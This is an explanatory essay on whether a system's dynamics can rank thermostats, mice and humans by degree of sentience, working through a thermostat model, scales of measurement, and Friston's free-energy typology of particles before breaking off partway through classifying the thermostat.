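# Graded sentience: can the dynamics of a system place thermostats, mice and humans on one scale?

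## What would it mean to put a thermostat, a mouse and a human on one scale?

Graded sentience is the idea that sentience comes in degrees, so that very different things could be ranked on one scale. Some scientists have tried to build such a scale from dynamics, meaning the way a system's states change over time. The fullest attempt is based on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds, roughly, that one can describe anything that stays distinct from its surroundings as if it inferred their causes. On this basis, Friston and his collaborators sort things into kinds, from inert objects up to beings with beliefs about their own beliefs. Integrated information theory, which measures how far a system's causal structure exceeds that of its parts, yields a different ordering, and several measures of brain activity yield others.

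A thermostat, a mouse and a human make good test cases because people differ so much in how confident they are that each one feels. Nobody seriously doubts that humans feel. Doubt about mice is possible but rare. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) reports having met very few people who can sustain a doubt about mammals such as cats, dogs and rats. A thermostat senses its surroundings and acts on them, but almost everyone thinks it feels nothing. Philosophers have found it hard to say what it lacks.

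### Three things called sentience

The word "sentience" covers at least three properties, and a scale for one of them need not be a scale for the others.

In the thinnest sense, sentience is "an attribute of behaviour that rests on inference" (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022, *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*). A system is sentient in this sense if an observer can describe its inner states as tracking the probable causes of what reaches its sensors. A thermostat qualifies, but only weakly, because it has a single degree of freedom with which to represent the world and act on it. This usage sounds odd today, but nineteenth-century physiologists sometimes used "sentience" for mere responsiveness to stimuli, and wrote of a "sentient surface" on the body (Evan Thompson, 2022, *Could All Life Be Sentient?*).

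Felt experience is different from inference. Philosophers call it phenomenal consciousness and usually introduce it with Thomas Nagel's phrase that there is "something it is like" to be the system. Seeing red and smelling coffee involve felt experience, but making red blood cells in one's bone marrow does not. Friston also separates felt experience from inference. In Friston and Sobrado's interview *If I Exist, I Have Adapted* (2026), he looks for subjective experience only in larger systems, "beyond thermostats, viruses and small insects".

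Valence is the good or bad feel of an experience, as in pleasure and pain. Birch reserves "sentience" for the capacity to have experiences with valence, which is also the usual meaning in animal welfare research. Felt experience might exist without valence. Birch mentions Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka's speculation that the earliest nerve nets produced a raw feeling without content, something like static on a television screen. An animal with only that feeling would be phenomenally conscious, but nothing would feel good or bad to it.

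Inference, felt experience and valence differ in how closely they bear on moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entity has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Valence has the most obvious connection, because if an animal can suffer, that is a reason to spare it, whatever the effect on anyone else. Philosophers disagree about whether felt experience with no pleasant or unpleasant side would be enough. Inference alone looks like a poor basis for moral status. Describing a thermostat as inferring the temperature gives us no reason to treat it kindly, unless inference somehow brings feeling with it. A ranking by inference could therefore be sound without showing which systems matter morally.

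### A thermostat in four rules

A dynamical system is a set of changing quantities together with the rule by which they change. A simple heating system has four such quantities: the temperature of the room, the reading of a metal strip that serves as the sensor, the position of a switch, and the heater. Let the set point be 20 °C and let time run in steps of one minute. Every value depends only on the values one minute earlier:

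- **Room.** It warms by 0.5 °C if the heater was on, and cools by 0.25 °C if the heater was off.
- **Strip.** Its reading equals the earlier room temperature.
- **Switch.** It goes on if the strip read 19 °C or less, goes off if the strip read 21 °C or more, and otherwise stays as it was.
- **Heater.** It copies the earlier position of the switch.

The four values at one moment make up the state of the system. Starting from a room at 18 °C with everything off, the rules give this run:

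| Minute | Room (°C) | Strip (°C) | Switch | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.00 | 18.00 | off | off |
| 1 | 17.75 | 18.00 | on | off |
| 2 | 17.50 | 17.75 | on | on |
| 3 | 18.00 | 17.50 | on | on |
| 4 | 18.50 | 18.00 | on | on |
| 5 | 19.00 | 18.50 | on | on |
| 6 | 19.50 | 19.00 | on | on |
| 7 | 20.00 | 19.50 | on | on |
| 8 | 20.50 | 20.00 | on | on |
| 9 | 21.00 | 20.50 | on | on |
| 10 | 21.50 | 21.00 | on | on |
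| 11 | 22.00 | 21.50 | off | on |
| 12 | 22.50 | 22.00 | off | off |
| 13 | 22.25 | 22.50 | off | off |

The room gets colder at first because the cold takes two minutes to affect the heater through the switch. The same delay then makes the temperature overshoot the set point, and it never settles at 20 °C. From minute 29 onwards, it repeats a cycle of exactly 27 minutes, rising from 18.25 to 22.75 °C in nine minutes and falling back in eighteen.

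A dynamical signature is a property computed from how a system's states change over time, without regard to its material, its anatomy or what it reports. The loop's 27-minute period is one example, and its lopsided shape is another. Under these rules the room warms fast and cools slowly, so anyone who knew them could tell whether a recording was running backwards. Both signatures would stay the same if an engineer replaced the metal strip with a digital sensor that had the same one-minute delay. Because such signatures don't depend on material, they are attractive for comparing a mouse with a machine.

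Real rooms are less tidy. Doors open, draughts come and go, and strips misread. Theorists handle this by adding a random term to the rule. Friston and colleagues start from an equation of this form:

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + \omega$$

Here x is the state and ẋ is its rate of change. The flow f(x) is the lawful part, which the four rules above supply in one-minute steps, and ω stands for fast random fluctuations. If a door opens during minute 6 and leaves the room at 18.5 °C instead of 19.5 °C, the system recovers and follows the same course two minutes late. If instead the strip wrongly reads 21 °C for one minute at minute 8, the switch goes off at minute 9 and stays off until the room has cooled, because only a reading of 19 °C or less can turn it on again. The heater stops two minutes early and the room peaks at 21.5 °C. The effect of a disturbance therefore depends on where it enters the system.

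Fluctuations also mean that the starting state no longer determines the whole future, only how probable each future is. The most probable path is the one on which every fluctuation is zero. This uncertainty is why it makes sense to describe the system in terms of inference. An observer could work out exactly how warm the room was a minute earlier from the reading of a noiseless strip, but a noisy reading only makes some temperatures more likely than others. Something that responds well to the noisy reading is therefore doing something like statistical inference.

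### Kinds, ranks and amounts

"Scale" is as ambiguous a word as "sentience". A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years debating whether anyone can measure human sensation. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) tried to settle the dispute by proposing that measurement means assigning numerals to things by a rule, and that different rules support different conclusions.

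The weakest rule sorts things into kinds and produces what Stevens called a nominal scale. The numerals are labels, like the numbers on football shirts, so swapping two of them loses no information. To sort systems by sentience in this way, a theorist needs a test for whether two systems belong to the same kind, and competent people must get the same result when they apply it. The test doesn't rank the kinds as higher or lower.

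A ranking, or ordinal scale, requires an operation for deciding which of two things has more of a property. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. Only the order of the numbers matters, so ranking the thermostat at 1, the mouse at 2 and the human at 3 is equivalent to ranking them at 1, 50 and 51. The first ranking therefore doesn't imply that the mouse is halfway between the other two. The evidence has to show that the ordering is consistent and give some reason to think that systems with more of the measured property have more of the sentience in question.

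A ratio scale, the strongest type, also requires a way to tell when two ratios are equal and a zero that means none at all. Degrees Celsius mark equal intervals, but their zero is a convention, so a room at 20 °C is not twice as warm as one at 10 °C. Stevens called such a scale an interval scale, and thought that absolute temperature probably did support ratios. The claim that a human is a hundred times as sentient as a mouse requires a ratio scale.

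Evidence for a ratio between a mouse's sentience and a human's would have to come indirectly, from a theory already trusted on other grounds. Stevens thought ratios of sensation were possible in at least one case, the sone scale of loudness, which he had helped to build by asking listeners to judge the loudness ratios of pairs of tones. Those listeners could compare the tones because they heard both, but no subject has had both a mouse's experience and a human's, so nobody can make the corresponding judgement.

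Precise numbers can hide this difficulty. The period of the heating loop is a duration, and durations form a ratio scale, so a 54-minute loop lasts exactly twice as long as a 27-minute one. It would be absurd to conclude that the slower thermostat is twice as sentient, or half as sentient. The ratio applies to the loops' durations, and applying it to sentience requires a separate argument.

Statisticians have disputed Stevens's scheme from the start. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to software that uses it to guide data analysis, and complain that this use ignores long-standing criticisms. But their objections are mostly about which statistics an analyst may run, and don't remove the difference between saying "another kind", "more" and "twice as much". None of these options covers the possibility, raised in the 2021 essay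 *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, that experience could be graded without any single line from less to more, unlike height, which has one numerical scale.

### How the thermostat became the lowest case

The thermostat owes its place in this debate to two arguments, about different senses of sentience.

The earlier one came from John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) held that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. His thermostat, like the one in the table, switches the heat on a degree below the set temperature and off a degree above it. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no others,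 such as an opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo or a belief that it believes the room is too hot. The thermostat need not even understand the concept "too cold", since the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language.

McCarthy thought the beliefs we ascribe to a system should be consistent, arise from observation, and lead to action that serves its goal. There should also be no more of them than the behaviour requires, which rules out beliefs for stones. A thermostat meets these conditions, but he conceded that ascribing beliefs to it helps an engineer very little, because anyone can understand a thermostat without them. He admitted to pressing the case "partly as a provocation". He did see one advantage in it, since thermostats work by many different mechanisms and the same three beliefs can be ascribed to all of them.

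In the worked example, the strip reads 20 °C at minute 8, with the heater on, and again at minute 23, with the heater off. On McCarthy's account, the thermostat believes both times that the room is OK, and he said it has no opinion about whether the heat is on. His description therefore leaves out a difference that the dynamical description has to include, because the room's temperature is about to change differently in the two cases.

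Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which the philosopher John Searle recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and getting the three beliefs in reply. Searle found this very funny and offered it as his favourite exaggerated claim for computers, but it is funny only if belief means something fuller than McCarthy meant by it. McCarthy's thermostat is sentient at most in the inferential sense, and his argument doesn't imply that it feels warm or cold.

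In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), David Chalmers explored the idea that experience goes along with information. He faced the objection that information is everywhere, even in a thermostat. He could have restricted the kind of information that counts, but he chose to consider what would follow if a thermostat did have experiences. A thermostat has three information states, which lead to heating, cooling or no action. If experience goes along with information, there should be three corresponding experiences, different from one another and with no further structure. Even comparing them to seeing black, white and grey would credit the thermostat with too much.

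To make this idea seem less outlandish, Chalmers considered progressively simpler systems. Humans have rich experience. Dogs and mice plausibly have some too, because a mouse makes many perceptual distinctions and it is natural to suppose that its experience contains matching ones. The same reasoning applies to lizards, fish and slugs. If experience were to "wink out" while perception was still fairly complex, it would have to either vanish abruptly or diminish faster than perception does, and Chalmers found both awkward. Any exact cut-off would also seem arbitrary, because one more element could make the difference between a conscious system and an unconscious one. He suggested that the natural place to find the simplest experience is the system with the simplest perception.

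This argument shifts the burden of proof more than it proves anything, as Chalmers acknowledged. He denied that he had demonstrated anything about thermostats. He allowed that they might have only some precursor of experience, or that a further constraint on information might exclude them altogether. The argument's weak point is that it treats a thermostat as a slug with most of the distinctions removed. That comparison fails if experience depends on something other than making distinctions. *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*, a reply to Chalmers, proposes one alternative. It argues that if consciousness is an adaptation for addressing the problems of living, most non-living things are not even candidates for it. Chalmers had anticipated this objection and could not see why being alive should make a difference in principle, and neither side has an experiment that would settle the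 question.

Chalmers also found the simplicity of models like the thermostat useful. His *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, a response to Lloyd's proposal of small neural networks as models of consciousness, argues that a simple model exposes a problem that complicated ones hide. Every number in the table above follows from four rules, none of which refers to feeling. Adding more rules would explain more behaviour, but on Chalmers's view it would not help explain why there is any experience.

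Chalmers also did not know whether a thermostat in a constant state would have an experience, or whether it would have one only while its state was changing, although he reported an intuition that experience requires some sort of activity. This question matters for any ranking by dynamics. Counting the states available to a system would rank a thermostat the same whether or not its state was changing, whereas a measure computed from a recording of its changing states would distinguish the two cases.

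## How does the free energy principle sort systems by their dynamics?

Friston and colleagues start from the equation that described the draughty room, which combines a lawful flow with random fluctuations, and ask what must be true of anything that stays distinct from its surroundings. They get most of their kinds of system by deleting terms from that equation. Each deletion removes an influence or a source of noise, which changes what an observer can say the system appears to be doing.

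The analysis uses paths instead of momentary states. A path is the whole course of a system over some interval, such as a room warming from 19 to 21 °C. Over a short interval, the position, speed, acceleration and so on at a single moment determine the path, so the analysis includes them as extra coordinates. A room at 20 °C and rising then differs from a room at 20 °C and falling, a difference that McCarthy's three beliefs left out.

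Every path has a probability, and its surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\ln p(x)$$

The further a path departs from the flow, the larger the fluctuations it requires and the higher its surprisal. The most likely path has no fluctuations. Physicists call it the path of least action, and most of the argument is about it.

### Inside, outside and boundary

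The authors next divide the states of the world into four groups: external states η (the surroundings), sensory states s, active states a and internal states μ. Each group has its own equation, and what matters is which letters are missing from the brackets:

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot{\eta} &= f_\eta(\eta, s, a) + \omega_\eta \\
\dot{s} &= f_s(\eta, s, a) + \omega_s \\
\dot{a} &= f_a(s, a, \mu) + \omega_a \\
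\dot{\mu} &= f_\mu(s, a, \mu) + \omega_\mu
\end{aligned}$$

External states have no direct effect on active or internal states, and internal states have no direct effect on external or sensory ones. The heating loop fits this pattern, with the room as external, the strip as sensory, the switch as internal and the heater as active. The room can move the switch only through the strip, and the switch can warm the room only through the heater.

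Sensory and active states together form the Markov blanket. Once someone knows the blanket's path, the inside and the outside carry no further information about each other:

$$p(\eta, \mu \mid s, a) = p(\eta \mid s, a)\; p(\mu \mid s, a)$$

This follows because each equation leaves out either η or μ. The surprisal of the whole system's path is a sum of four terms, one per equation, so no term contains both. With s and a fixed, the sum splits into a part about the outside and a part about the inside. The split also requires the four sources of noise to be independent, so a lightning strike that jolted the room and the switch together would break it.

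The surface of a cell is a standard example of a blanket. *Answering Schrödinger's question* adds the sensory linings of the body and a well-chosen ring of World Wide Web nodes around a province. Friston and colleagues call anything with a blanket and an inside a "particle", whatever its size. Critics dispute whether such boundaries exist in nature or modellers draw them.

### How an internal path can encode a belief

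The step from boundaries to beliefs is short. Internal states respond only to the blanket and to each other, so for every blanket path there is one most likely internal path. For every blanket path there is also one probability distribution over what is happening outside, namely the one a perfect statistician would work out from the blanket's record. Friston and colleagues pair the two. If different blanket paths always lead to different internal paths, an observer can go straight from the internal path to the distribution:

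$$q_{\mu}(\eta) = p(\eta \mid s, a)$$

Here μ is the most likely internal path, and q is the "belief" about the outside that it encodes.

A barometer illustrates this. Suppose its needle settles at a different angle for each history of air pressure, and a meteorologist has written a table that gives the chance of a storm for each angle. Anyone with the table can read the needle as a belief about the weather. If two histories with different chances of a storm left the needle at the same angle, the table could not give the right chance for both, so the pairing of histories with angles has to be one-to-one. The barometer works without the table, and "belief" here means only a probability distribution that something physical can represent.

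For linear systems, a lemma gives the conditions under which the pairing exists. For nonlinear systems, which include all living things, the only argument offered is that many maps of the right type are available. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, 2024) defines a particle as anything with a blanket that lasts for some time, and a *cognitive* particle as one whose internal paths also encode beliefs about the outside. Earlier treatments included the beliefs in the definition of a particle.

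### Variational free energy

Variational free energy is a score for how well a belief fits both the evidence and what was already probable. A lower score is better:

$$F = \underbrace{D_{KL}[\,q(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta)\,]}_{\text{complexity}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[\,\ln p(s, a, \mu \mid \eta)\,]}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

The complexity term measures how far the belief has moved from the prior, or what was probable before any evidence came in. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Accuracy is the average log probability that the belief assigns to the particle's own states, including what its sensors registered.

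Suppose a room is cold one day in five. A crude sensor reads "cold" on 80% of cold days and also, wrongly, on 20% of warm ones. Today it reads "cold". Out of a hundred days, the twenty cold ones produce sixteen such readings and the eighty warm ones also produce sixteen, so the right conclusion is a 50% chance that the room is cold. The table compares that belief with two others, using base-2 logarithms so that the units are bits:

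| Belief that the room is cold | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (ignore the sensor) | 0.00 | −1.92 | 1.92 |
| 50% (correct) | 0.32 | −1.32 | 1.64 |
| 100% (trust it completely) | 2.32 | −0.32 | 2.64 |

Ignoring the sensor reduces accuracy, while trusting it completely improves accuracy but adds too much complexity. The correct belief has the lowest free energy, 1.64 bits. This equals the surprisal of a "cold" reading, which occurs on 32 days in a hundred.

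That match is general, because the same quantity can take another form:

$$F = D_{KL}[\,q(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta \mid s, a)\,] + \mathcal{L}(s, a, \mu)$$

The divergence is zero when the belief is correct and positive otherwise. The belief is correct by definition on the most likely internal path, so free energy equals surprisal there, and whatever minimises one minimises the other. One can therefore describe this path as descending towards lower free energy, as a system doing statistical inference would.

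Friston and colleagues call the proof "straightforward by construction", which also limits it, because no observation could have contradicted it. Observation can settle whether a particular system has the required boundary and pairing. Friston and colleagues also hold that one can say only that a particle looks as if it is inferring, because its internal states lie behind the blanket. In the interview with Sobrado, Friston denies that the principle is a theory at all, let alone a theory of consciousness. He compares it, as a method for describing things, to the principle of least action in physics.

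### Inert and active particles

The kinds now follow from changes to the four equations:

| Kind | Change to the equations | Behaviour it licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Inert | No active states | Filtering |
| Active | Active states present | Inference that can show in action |
| Conservative | Active, with no noise on s, a or μ | Homeostasis |
| Strange | Conservative, with a removed from the equation for μ | Planning |

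An inert particle has sensory and internal states but no active ones. The world affects it, and its internal states have no way to affect the world in return. Its most likely behaviour is what engineers call filtering, the estimation of a changing quantity from noisy readings. A phone does this when it works out its position from unreliable satellite signals. The internal path follows a rule with two parts:

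$$\dot{\mu} = D\mu - \nabla_{\mu} F$$

The term Dμ carries the estimate forward at its current speed and acceleration. The other term corrects the estimate in whichever direction lowers free energy. The noisier the readings usually are, the smaller the correction. Together, the two terms generalise the Kalman–Bucy filter.

Nobody outside an inert particle could observe it filtering, because nothing inside it ever reaches the outside. The paper gives the interior of a black hole as an example. It concludes that its definition "precludes any form of panpsychism", the view that mind is everywhere, since any claim about minds could concern only active particles. This conclusion seems too strong. An inert particle's internal paths satisfy the same mathematics as an active one's, and the argument shows only that nobody could check whether the inert particle has a mind. That is a good reason to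 make no claim either way about minds in inert things.

Active states can express inference, because they respond to internal states and change the surroundings. But having active states isn't enough to make a system's actions look sensible. Suppose a molecular collision jerks a bacterium's tail. The jerk stirs the water, so a record of the tail's movements contains information about the surroundings that the bacterium's sensory record lacks. Because the bacterium's movements are partly accidental, we can't describe them simply as a response to what it senses. The paper calls particles with this sort of noise dissipative.

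### Conservative particles

In a conservative particle, only the external equation has noise; the sensory, active and internal equations have none. The world is still unpredictable, but the particle responds to it lawfully. The sensory path completely determines the active and internal paths, so these contain no extra information about the outside. Action, as well as internal change, therefore descends towards lower free energy.

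Action can lower free energy only by increasing accuracy, which depends on what the senses register. It cannot reduce complexity, which measures how far a belief departs from the prior, because moving a limb changes neither the belief nor the prior. If an animal's internal states encode a body temperature of 37 °C and its senses register 36 °C, shivering lowers free energy by raising the reading to match the prediction. This is homeostasis, the maintenance of some quantity near a fixed value, and it has been compared with the behaviour of a thermostat or noise-cancelling equipment.

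The condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Random jolts tend to average out in large objects, so all macroscopic particles could arguably be conservative, according to the paper. A particle with noisy senses may also be redescribed as conservative, the paper notes, by counting the sensory noise among the fast-changing states of the outside world. Whether a thing counts as conservative therefore depends partly on how coarsely someone describes it and whether they assign the noise to its senses or to the outside world.

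The name comes from the motion that remains when fluctuations are small. Any such flow has a part that pushes the system towards more probable states and a part that circulates among equally probable ones. As the fluctuations shrink, circulation dominates, and the system keeps returning close to where it has been, much as the heating loop does. Circulation also has a direction, which reverses when a recording of it is played backwards.

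### Expected free energy

Variational free energy scores a belief about what is going on now. Expected free energy scores a course of action by its likely sensory results:

$$E(a, \mu) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\ln p(s)]}_{\text{expected cost}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}[\,p(\eta \mid s, a, \mu)\,\|\,p(\eta \mid a, \mu)\,]\big]}_{\text{expected information gain}}$$

Expected cost and expected information gain are averages over the sensations that would follow from a course of action. The cost of a sensation is its surprisal, which is low for sensations typical of the particle. Information gain is how much the sensations would change what one could conclude about the outside. Friston and colleagues prove that, for conservative particles, expected cost minus expected information gain equals the surprisal of the course of action. The most likely actions therefore combine low expected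 cost with high expected information gain.

For example, a garden bird might direct half of its glances at a bush, a quarter at a bare wall and the rest elsewhere, with a cat in the bush half of the time. An occupied bush, an empty bush and the wall then each make up a quarter of what the bird sees, so each sight has a surprisal of 2 bits. Looking at the wall provides no information, so its expected free energy is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. Looking at the bush shows whether the cat is there, which provides 1 bit of information because both outcomes are equally likely, so its expected free energy is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. A surprisal of 2 bits corresponds to a probability of a quarter and a surprisal of 1 bit to a half, so the calculation returns the frequencies of glances assumed at the start.

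An observer could call this bird curious, because it prefers an informative glance to an uninformative one with the same expected cost. However, "cost" here measures rarity, not displeasure. The sight of the cat has the same cost as the sight of an empty bush because the bird sees both equally often, so expected cost is no substitute for valence. The example is also circular, because the bird's "preferences" came from a record of what it usually sees and were then used to explain why it looks where it does. To predict anything, a modeller has to specify the preferred sensations in advance, as in the paper's simulations.

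The formula is attractive mainly because it contains several older theories as special cases. It reduces to the criterion statisticians use to choose the most informative experiment if the cost term is dropped, and to expected utility, which economists use to model choices, if information gain is dropped. Because the formula includes both terms, conservative particles appear to seek what suits them and to reduce their uncertainty, with no separate rule for trading one against the other.

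### Strange particles

The last deletion removes the direct influence of active states on internal ones. The internal equation shrinks from f(s, a, μ) to f(s, μ). (The wiring of the heating loop has this feature too, since its switch responds to the strip and not to the heater.) The inside can now find out what the particle is doing only from the sensory consequences. Action joins the weather, the food and everything else as a hidden cause of sensation, and the belief that internal paths encode grows to include it:

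$$q_{\mu}(\eta, a) = p(\eta, a \mid s)$$

The authors call such particles strange, after Douglas Hofstadter's "strange loops", hierarchies in which every step seems to lead upwards but the last one returns to the start.

The internal paths of a strange particle minimise generalised free energy. This has the same form as before, complexity minus accuracy, but it covers beliefs about actions as well as about surroundings. Expected free energy supplies the prior for actions, giving informative and characteristic actions a high prior probability. The particle's internal states encode the expectation that it will act in these ways, and its active states then produce the sensations that such actions would bring.

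This is why the paper associates strange particles with planning. A homeostatic system corrects a deviation that has already reached its senses. A system that encodes beliefs about its own future actions and their results can act before a deviation occurs, as a person does by putting on a coat before going out instead of shivering later. Physiologists call such anticipatory regulation allostasis.

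An observer who saw only behaviour might not notice the difference between a strange particle and a merely conservative one. Conservative particles already act as if to lower expected free energy, and Friston and colleagues say that the active paths of strange particles still descend on ordinary variational free energy, as they do in conservative ones. Strangeness depends on what the internal states encode, and those states lie behind the blanket. To detect it, a researcher has to infer the particle's internal workings from its senses and actions, or get past the blanket with something like a brain scanner.

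Simulations illustrate this sort of behaviour. In one, an agent looks at a picture of a face and has three hypotheses, that the face is upright, upside down or rotated. With all other preferences switched off, it makes eight eye movements, each to wherever expected free energy is lowest. It grows more confident in the right hypothesis and tends not to look again at a place it has just inspected, because there is little left to learn there. People's eyes move in a similar way. In another simulation, an artificial arm produces something like handwriting because its model expects the finger to be drawn to a sequence of points. One of the internal states responds to downstrokes both when the agent writes and when it watches the same movement, a little like the mirror neurons recorded in monkeys. Because the hypotheses and expectations were built into these agents, the simulations show that the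 equations can generate such behaviour, but not whether any animal works this way.

### The fish that does not know it acts

Friston and colleagues use the example of a fish to show what a strange particle lacks. An observer sees the fish searching for food. The fish has beliefs about its surroundings and its movements, but is "unaware it is the agent of its actions". According to its beliefs, it is gliding through the water on a lucky course that keeps bringing food to its mouth.

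According to Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, a strange particle encodes beliefs about its external and active paths but none about its internal paths. It therefore can't represent any relation between its internal states and its actions. It has agency, since its internal states produce its actions, but it has no sense of agency.

Friston and colleagues add the caveat that a fish might learn to associate particular neural events with their sensory consequences, and so become aware that it can control them. This fits poorly with the explanation above, because to learn such an association, some part of the fish would have to keep track of what another part was doing, and the fish would then no longer be a plain strange particle.

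### Beliefs about beliefs

A metacognitive particle has internal states that keep track of other internal states. Da Costa and Sandved-Smith (2024), in *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles*, obtain one by the method that produced strangeness, which is to cut a direct influence and so turn its source into something to infer. They split the internal states into a lower level μ⁽¹⁾ and a higher level μ⁽²⁾, and remove the direct effect of the lower on the higher. The higher level then has to infer the lower one from the senses:

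$$Q_{\mu^{(2)}}(\eta, a, \mu^{(1)}) = P(\eta, a, \mu^{(1)} \mid s)$$

The lower level's states already stand for beliefs about the world, so a probability distribution over those states is a belief about a belief. The paper's example is a person who notices with surprise that they can no longer taste coffee, looks inward and acts on what they find.

In their longer paper, Sandved-Smith and Da Costa call this passive metacognition. They write that such a particle can't directly influence the beliefs it has beliefs about, although their example equations do let the higher level act on the lower. It clearly lacks a separate set of active states for influencing them. The wiring requirement is also easy to meet. In a heating controller, for example, one component might average the sensor's readings and pass the average to a switch that sends no signal back. The averaging component would then meet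 the wiring requirement for the higher level, with the switch as the lower level. If the required pairing between its states and probabilities also held, the controller would have beliefs about beliefs, though in a sense very different from introspection.

Active metacognition requires a particle inside a particle. The inner particle, which is the higher level, has its own Markov blanket within the outer one, with sensory states that register the lower level and active states that change it. Suppose the lower level encodes the belief that a room is at 20 °C, give or take 2 °C. This belief has two parameters, the average and the precision, which is high when the spread is small. The inner particle can encode beliefs about both parameters and can also change the parameters themselves. If it raises the precision, the same estimate carries more weight. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa call such changes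 mental actions, and treat control of precision as a proxy for attention.

A nested particle is called comprehensively metacognitive if its higher level encodes beliefs about every parameter of the lower one, and partially metacognitive if it encodes beliefs about only some of them. Passive metacognition is always partial, because the higher level's own states are among the parameters of the particle's belief about the world.

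The definition allows more than two levels. A third particle could sit inside the second and encode beliefs about its beliefs, and so on. The trade-off from the free energy formula limits the number of levels, since each new one adds complexity that better predictions must outweigh. On this account, there is always an innermost level, called the "cognitive core", that no other level has beliefs about, so a system could never represent itself completely.

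They also speculate that, if experience corresponds to the beliefs that internal paths encode, a particle without metacognition might have experiences but no sense of acting or of being separate from the world. They acknowledge that the link between such beliefs and experience is still debated, and the mathematics does not establish it.

### Measuring the sense of agency

Metacognition gives Sandved-Smith and Da Costa what the fish lacked. A nested strange particle can encode a joint distribution over its lower-level internal states and its actions, and the authors identify this distribution with the sense of agency. To measure its strength, they ask how far it differs from the distribution that would hold if internal state and action were independent. Statisticians call this difference mutual information:

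$$I = \sum_{\mu^{(1)},\,a} Q(\mu^{(1)}, a)\, \log_2 \frac{Q(\mu^{(1)}, a)}{Q(\mu^{(1)})\,Q(a)}$$

Take a system with two lower-level internal states, "reach" and "rest", and an arm that either moves or stays still. The higher level gives each internal state a probability of 0.5. The "reach" state encodes an 80% belief that the arm is moving, and the "rest" state a 20% belief. Multiplying these gives the joint probabilities:

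| | Arm moves | Arm still | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reach** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Rest** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If internal state and action were independent, every cell would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each 0.4 cell contributes 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) ≈ 0.271 bits, and each 0.1 cell contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) ≈ −0.132 bits. Two cells of each type give a total of about 0.28 bits. A system that modelled its internal states and actions as unrelated would score zero, and one that modelled them as perfectly matched would score 1 bit, the maximum for a table with two equally likely internal states.

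The paper calls the measure subjective because it depends on what the system's states encode, which may differ from the facts. Someone who wrongly believed that their wishes controlled the traffic lights could score highly on a version of it. Mutual information is also symmetric, so internal states that tracked the arm's movements well without producing them could yield the same table and the same 0.28 bits. A system with the 0.4s and 0.1s swapped could also score 0.28 bits, even though its arm usually moved when it was set to rest. The paper describes the sense of agency as a belief that actions depend causally on internal states, but the measure captures only the correlation between them.

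### Ordered kinds and possible degrees

Friston and colleagues refer to a "sentient hierarchy". Their definitions nest, since every strange particle is conservative and every conservative particle is active. But nesting alone doesn't make a ranking. Squares are nested within rectangles, and rectangles within quadrilaterals, yet a square is no more a quadrilateral than any other four-sided shape. In Stevens's terms, the definitions give a nominal scale, and an ordinal scale needs a further reason to put one kind above another.

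The best candidate for that reason is what the beliefs are about. A merely conservative particle's beliefs are about its surroundings. A strange particle's beliefs are also about its own actions, and a metacognitive particle's beliefs are also about some of its own beliefs. Each seems to cover more than the one before, which is reasonable as an ordering of inference.

Even so, the kinds don't quite form a single ranking. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's general equations for nested particles include both noise and the direct influence of action on internal states, so a particle can be metacognitive without being strange or even conservative. Such a particle encodes beliefs about its own beliefs, while an ordinary strange particle encodes beliefs about its own actions, and the typology has no rule for ranking one above the other.

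Friston's own account in the interview is closer to a series of levels. The first is modelling the consequences of one's actions, and the second is the hypothesis that "it is me that is acting". Then come deeper layers that represent oneself in a particular situation and state of mind and can act on the layers below. But he adds that subjective experience would be unnecessary in a world without others, because the question of who did what arises only when others are present. On that view, a system's place on the scale would depend on the presence of others as well as on its own dynamics.

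Systems of the same kind can still differ by degree. Friston and colleagues deliberately leave open how far ahead a particle's expected free energy extends. Their examples range from chemotaxis, in which a bacterium steers more or less by reflex in response to the chemicals around it, to curiosity and other behaviour that brings benefits only later. The number of nested levels could be another measure of degree. But as with the period of the heating loop, doubling the planning distance or the number of levels would not by itself make a system twice as sentient. The two measures can also rank systems differently. One system might plan a year ahead with no beliefs about its own beliefs, while another might plan a minute ahead with three levels of them. The theory gives no way to weigh planning distance against the number of levels.

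## Which kind is a thermostat, a mouse or a human, and who decides?

Friston and colleagues mostly leave readers to decide which systems belong to which kind. They compare conservative particles to a thermostat, to which they attribute weak sentience, and illustrate strange particles with a fish. But in the interview with Sobrado, Friston speaks of "clear divides" between things that an observer could and could not describe as having subjective experience, and he puts thermostats, viruses and small insects in the second group. He argues that, mathematically, a thing qualifies as inferring what it is doing only if there is "a disconnect" between its internal workings and its action on the world.

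This disconnect makes a conservative particle strange. A thermostat seems to have it, since the heater affects the switch only through the room and the strip.

### The thermostat

Besides the required wiring, a strange particle must have negligible noise in its own parts, and its internal path must correspond to the right probabilities for what is happening outside. A wall thermostat is large enough to meet the noise condition.

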